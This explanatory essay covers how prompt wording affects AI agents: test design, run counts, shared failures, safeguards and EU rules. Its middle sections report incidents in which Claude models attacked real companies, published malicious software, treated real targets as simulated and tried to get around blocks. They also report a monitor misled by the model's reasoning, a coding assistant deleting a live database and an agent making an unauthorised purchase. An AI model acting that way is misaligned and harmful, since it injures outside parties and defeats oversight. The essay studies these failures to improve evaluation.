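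A company that writes the prompt itself and never changes it should probably choose planner A. If customers write the prompts, the choice depends on how many of them write something like prompt 3. When fewer than about a quarter do, planner A still succeeds more often overall. But its failures then fall mostly on the customers who write such prompts, and the product would almost never work for them.

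A single robustness ratio would not resolve this, because the ratio depends on which prompt is treated as the original. If prompt 1 is the original, planner A's ratio is 0.52, because planner A averages 46.5% on the other two prompts. If prompt 3 is the original, the ratio is capped at 1, because planner A scores higher on both of the other prompts.

The tester should also find out why prompt 3 fails. If the prompt leaves out the list of commands, planner B may have guessed them. If planner A chose good actions in a format that the harness couldn't read, a small change to the software might fix the problem.

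### A test procedure

A test that can tell planners like these apart needs several prompts and several runs:

1. **State the question.** Write down which parts of the system stay fixed and which may change.
2. **Choose the prompts in advance.** Otherwise, the tester can drop the ones on which a favoured system fails. A set of six might include a prompt tuned for each of two systems, a plain task description, two paraphrases of it, and a request from someone who has never written a prompt for such a system.
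3. **Check what each prompt contains.** Mark which prompts are true paraphrases and which leave something out, so that it is clear what a failure means.
4. **Run every system with every prompt.** Use the same tasks each time and repeat the runs. Mix the order, so that a provider's update halfway through doesn't affect only one prompt.
5. **Split the variance and report the results.** Give the mean, the spread and the worst prompt for each system, and publish the prompts.

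The non-expert's request is included because experts may not think of what beginners leave out. One request can't represent all beginners, so testing a product for the public requires several.

### Swapping prompts between systems

A prompt shared by all systems may suit one better than the others, and prompts tuned for each system don't show how it performs with those written for another. *Matching Matters* (Chi, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by swapping task descriptions between systems. Its benchmark, AgentMeter, treats a model and its command-line interface, the harness it uses to run programs and edit files, as one system. The interface matters a great deal for some models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, passed 9 of 30 tasks with one interface and 18 with another.

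The swap used four systems and 16 tasks. A separate model read the record of each system's first attempt at a task, looked for places where the task description had caused trouble, and proposed clarifications. A filter rejected any clarification that changed the task or gave away the solution. The software kept a new description only if the system then scored higher, or scored the same at lower cost. Each system then attempted every task with the descriptions tuned for each of the four systems.

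The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the quality of the result with its cost:

| Model and interface | Original description | Tuned for this system | Tuned for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi | 0.353 | 0.509 | **0.457** |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Codex | 0.250 | **0.600** | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi | 0.341 | 0.517 | 0.438 |
| GLM-5.1, Qwen Code | **0.389** | 0.498 | 0.429 |

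Each way of testing produced a different winner. Qwen3.6-Plus with Codex came last when using the original descriptions, first when using its own, and last again when using the others'. Buyers who plan to tune the descriptions could reasonably choose a different system from buyers who don't.

Chi and colleagues also picked one of the four tuned descriptions at random for each task, ranked the systems on the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. GLM-5.1, the original winner, came first in only 9.6% of the rankings, and Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi came first in 40.2%. They recommend averaging over all four sets of descriptions, so that the ranking depends less on any one of them.

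The experiment's data are weaker than its design. Each system attempted each task only once per description, so small differences such as 0.457 against 0.438 could easily be chance. The 10,000 draws reuse the same attempts, so they can't correct for this. Scores with a system's own descriptions are also partly luck, because the software kept only descriptions that had produced a better result. Some of the new descriptions also add details. For example, one task asks for the number of undefeated fighters in each weight class, and some of the tuned versions add that the table must include classes with none. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to missing details as well as to wording.

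### How many runs are enough?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores change by chance alone. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings and ran each combination ten times on 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Across runs with the same setup, the gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Qwen3-32B's scores in one of the harnesses still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model's output fully predictable. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens before the outputs diverged slightly. In one run, it then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

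The number of runs a test needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. The usual formula, which reproduces their figures, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Here n is the number of runs for each system, σ is the standard deviation of its score between runs, and δ is the true difference between the systems. With this many runs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points for 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, it would be about √5 times as large, or 3.4 points.

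| True difference | Runs with 500 tasks | Runs with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 177 |
| 2 points | 9 | 45 |
| 5 points | 2 | 8 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |

By this estimate, the harness experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with two runs of 100 tasks, could reliably detect differences of about 10 points, but not the 2.5-to-5-point differences between models. The same formula applies to comparing two prompts for one system. One run per prompt would be enough to detect planner A's collapse, but confirming a 2-point difference between planner B's prompts would take 45 runs of each, which is hardly worthwhile.

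Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. In its own training harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The 15.5% figure matters most to someone who needs the same job done every day.

More runs can't make up for too few prompts. If a tester uses k prompts with n runs each, the standard error of a system's mean score is

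√(τ² / k + σ² / (k × n))

where τ is the standard deviation of its true scores across prompts. Suppose τ is 10 points, σ is 3.4 and there is money for 12 runs. Two prompts with six runs each give a standard error of 7.1 points, and six prompts with two runs each give 4.2. The tester should therefore spend most of the budget on more prompts and keep at least two runs of each, to separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

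### Splitting the variance

The scores in a grid of systems and prompts vary for four reasons:

Total variance = systems + prompts + systems × prompts + runs

Scores vary partly because the systems differ on average, partly because some prompts are better or worse for all systems, and partly because some prompts affect some systems more than others. This last part is called the interaction. Without it, every prompt would rank the systems the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same kind of split for models and harnesses.

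If we treat the six scores of planners A and B as exact, with no variation between runs, differences between the planners account for 1.5% of the variance, differences between the prompts for 53%, and the interaction between planner and prompt for 46%. With an interaction this large, the choice of prompt can decide which planner scores higher. Planner B scored only 2 points lower with prompt 3 than with prompt 2, so it would be a mistake to read the 53% as showing that prompt 3 is bad for both planners. The full grid of scores should therefore be reported alongside the percentages.

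In real data, chance causes some of the variance between prompts, and the tester has to subtract it. The variance of planner B's three scores is 4. If each score were the average of two runs on 100 tasks, chance alone would produce a variance of about 5.6 (σ² / 2), so there would be no evidence that the prompt affects planner B.

Planner B's 7-point lead on the mean is also weak evidence that it would do better on prompts outside the test. If the three prompts are a random sample of what people write, planner A's mean of 61% has a standard error of 28 points, because its scores differ so much from prompt to prompt. Running each prompt a thousand times would barely reduce this error, and a fourth prompt could easily put planner A ahead.

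A useful report would give planner A's average score over three prompts chosen in advance (61%), the range of scores (5% to 90%), and the full text of the prompt that produced the 5%. Developers could then try to fix the failure, and buyers could judge whether their own users are likely to write similar prompts.

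## How far should a prompt-sensitive system be trusted with control?

Planner A scored 90% with one prompt and 5% with the third, so its success depended on the prompt. The 90% shows that the model can do the tasks, but a tester who had tried only the third prompt would have seen almost no sign of that ability.

If a tester measures several prompts accurately, the scores satisfy

worst possible score ≤ lowest tested ≤ highest tested ≤ best possible score

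A system's best possible score measures its ability, while its worst score over the prompts people will really use measures how badly it can fail. A test with only a few prompts tends to understate what a model can do and overstate how well it copes with poor instructions. This can make a system look safer than it is by hiding both dangerous abilities and failures.

High scores should also be interpreted with some care, because a prompt can contain much of the solution, as the full recipe did in the galaxy task by Wiedmann and colleagues.

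### Weak prompts in safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Testers call the work of getting a model to do its best "elicitation". If their elicitation is poor, they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Repeating a test with the same prompt doesn't show how a model will perform with a different one. If a model fails 60 attempts out of 60, the usual calculation puts its true success rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for the prompt used in the test. GPT-4 failed all 60 household games with mismatched examples in its prompt, yet it solved 14 of the same 60 with matching ones.

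The harness can also hide an ability. GPT-4o scored zero because the harness couldn't read its commands. The number of attempts matters too, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore try several strong prompts, check that failures aren't formatting errors, and allow many attempts.

Safeguards can also lower a score, because a refusal, like a misread prompt, doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests without the protections it puts on released models, so that it can measure what the underlying model can do. The models in the three incidents still had their safety training, though Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without it. Testing without protections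 is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

### False information in a cybersecurity exercise

In four incidents, Claude models reached real systems. Anthropic published an assessment of what went wrong in September 2026. An outside partner had built exercises in which the model had to find a secret in a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

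| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Decided the internet was a replica, but stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | Wrote that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
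| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system | Almost never considered that the target might be unrelated |

In July, before it had found the fourth incident, Anthropic judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, it had instead concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task despite possible harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

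The main evidence for biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and these copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from carrying out its original plan.

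The false statement in the prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the missing limits clearly mattered too. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when a message from the user forbade it. The prompt was both wrong and incomplete, and the models mostly failed to correct the wrong information even though they had the evidence to do so.

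These replays have limits. They start partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing what it had begun. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Answers to Anthropic's questions depended on the phrasing, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

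Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise but still often took severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

### Would a person have asked?

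People also fail when their instructions are bad. An employee given the wrong address will go to the wrong building, and nobody concludes that the employee can't be trusted. The usual reply is that people notice a mistake and ask about it more often than language models do.

Anthropic similarly suggests that when Mythos 5 tried to obtain money and a phone number to register an account, a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental finding. In the nudge experiment by Cherep and colleagues, people followed a random opening recommendation less often than any of the models, but that doesn't show they would have asked about it.

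How readily a model asks questions or gives up also depends on its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The one it released was penalised during training for unnecessary clarifying questions, and was not trained on a set of tasks that included impossible ones, where the right response was to accept failure. Employees found this version much more usable, but Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but it does show that a developer might train a model to ask fewer clarifying questions because people find them annoying.

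Designers can make stopping easier. When the internal research model discovered that its target had gone offline, it looked for other targets. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that the target was offline. The early Opus 4.6 model had a command for giving up and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working.

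The comparison with people also leaves out scale, since a company can send the same faulty prompt to thousands of agents and affect far more work than a bad instruction to one employee would.

### Failures that agents share

A common way to make an unreliable system safer is to use several copies, so that one can catch another's mistakes. If each of three agents fails 5% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³).

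Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a fault in the prompt they share, and that this fault always affects all of them. For n agents with failure rate f, of which a share β is common to all, the probability that all fail is approximately

βf + ((1 − β)f)ⁿ

With three agents, this is 0.005 + 0.045³, or about 0.51%. That is 41 times the figure for independent agents, although each agent on its own is as reliable as before.

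| Agents | All fail, independent | All fail, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

Adding more agents can't bring the second figure below 0.5%. Reducing it further requires making the agents less alike, for example by having different people write their prompts or by using different models. The tenth is an assumption, and finding the real share requires testing the agents together. The effect is smaller under a majority vote, where the shared fault raises the failure rate from about 0.7% to 1.1%, because the vote already goes wrong whenever two of the three agents fail.

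The four Opus 4.7 runs show how such a failure can happen. All four had the same task with the same fictional name and attacked the same real company, so a vote among them would have approved the attack.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews an agent's work afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

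### A robot arm with deliberate faults

Sometimes the model isn't the cause of a failure. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tried to separate the planner's failures from those of the rest of the robot. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked area. Either a conventional program or Llama 3, an older open model, wrote the plan, and the software then introduced faults. Each planner had 75 attempts under matched conditions.

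| Fault | Conventional program | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Outdated view of the scene | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Movements shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Outdated view and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Damaged plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The program succeeded in 64% of attempts overall and Llama 3 in 44%. Without the last row, both succeeded in 55%. Joy concludes that Llama 3 had no weakness in reasoning under physical faults, and that the whole difference came from the step that turns its text into commands.

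The first conclusion goes too far because each planner wrote its plan once, at the start, and could not react when the block slipped. The success rates also don't show a difference in safety violations. When the software shifted the arm's movements, the safety monitor recorded violations at all three levels of severity with Llama 3, but only at the highest level with the program.

The last row isn't a fair comparison either, because the program doesn't write its plan as text, so the fault couldn't affect it. By the study's own formula, the software should have damaged only about 46% of plans at the lowest setting and 73% at the middle one, yet Llama 3 failed all ten attempts at those settings, which had about a 0.4% chance of happening.

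The experiment is more useful as a test of a safeguard than as a measure of prompt sensitivity, because it damaged the planner's output and left its prompt unchanged. A format check rejected every damaged plan, and the arm never moved. The conventional program could have taken over at that point and finished the job. The study used one simple task, one old model and five attempts per setting, so it is weak evidence about robots in general.

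### Safeguards and their limits

The first safeguard is to keep prompts under version control, as programmers do with code. Developers record who made each change and why, along with the model version and harness settings. If performance drops, they can compare versions and restore the old one. But they can't tell from this record whether a statement in the prompt is true. The statement about internet access in Anthropic's prompts was false because the environment didn't match it. Developers should also check the facts in a prompt against the real system before each run.

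Retesting after every change to the prompt, model or tools will catch large drops in performance quickly. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, or 2,995 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no one could confirm by testing alone. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

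A test covers only the situations that someone thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Rules about what the agent may do belong in software as well as in the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Instructions can also become less effective during a run. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into replays of the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

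A check outside the model doesn't fade in this way, but it can still miss things. The software that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the incidents, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 also often tried to get around a block. Checks on individual actions, like the validators inside planners, also have to contain the right rules. The strongest check doesn't depend on judging individual actions. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had really been cut off from the internet.

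A fallback controller is a simpler system that takes over when the agent fails. It should not use the agent's model or prompt, or it may fail for the same reason. Invalid commands and repeated actions are good triggers for the fallback, but the agent's own confidence is a poor one, since agents with little information tend to overestimate how well they are doing. The fallback also needs a safe state to return to. A robot arm can usually stop, but a vehicle in traffic or a robot holding a hot pan may have to finish a movement first.

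Human approval works best for a small number of serious actions, such as payments and deletions. The Mythos 5 run contained almost 1,900 actions. Approving them all at 30 seconds each would take nearly 16 hours, and few people would read carefully for that long. The software must enforce the approval step rather than leave it to the agent. According to Rabanser and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator agent once made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. The person approving an action also needs evidence from outside the model, because an explanation that persuaded a monitor could also persuade a human.

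These limits suggest that a prompt-sensitive agent can reasonably act alone where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as when a robot opens the wrong drawer. Where a mistake could injure someone or destroy data, a high average score isn't enough to justify letting the agent act alone, and a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent's prompt should be able to stop it.

### What the rules require

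The European Union's AI Act sets a general robustness rule for "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness.

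The part about interaction with people could cover the different ways users phrase a request, but the article doesn't mention prompts or set a minimum score. It also doesn't require the declared accuracy to come from more than one prompt, so planner A's maker might be able to declare 90%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

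Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Robots mostly come under a different law, the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026). KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a 2026 amendment moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into that regulation, but the Commission still has to write them.

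The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, already requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A language model might not count as such a component if it only plans a robot's errands and separate controls prevent collisions, even if a poor prompt could make the robot fetch the wrong medicine.
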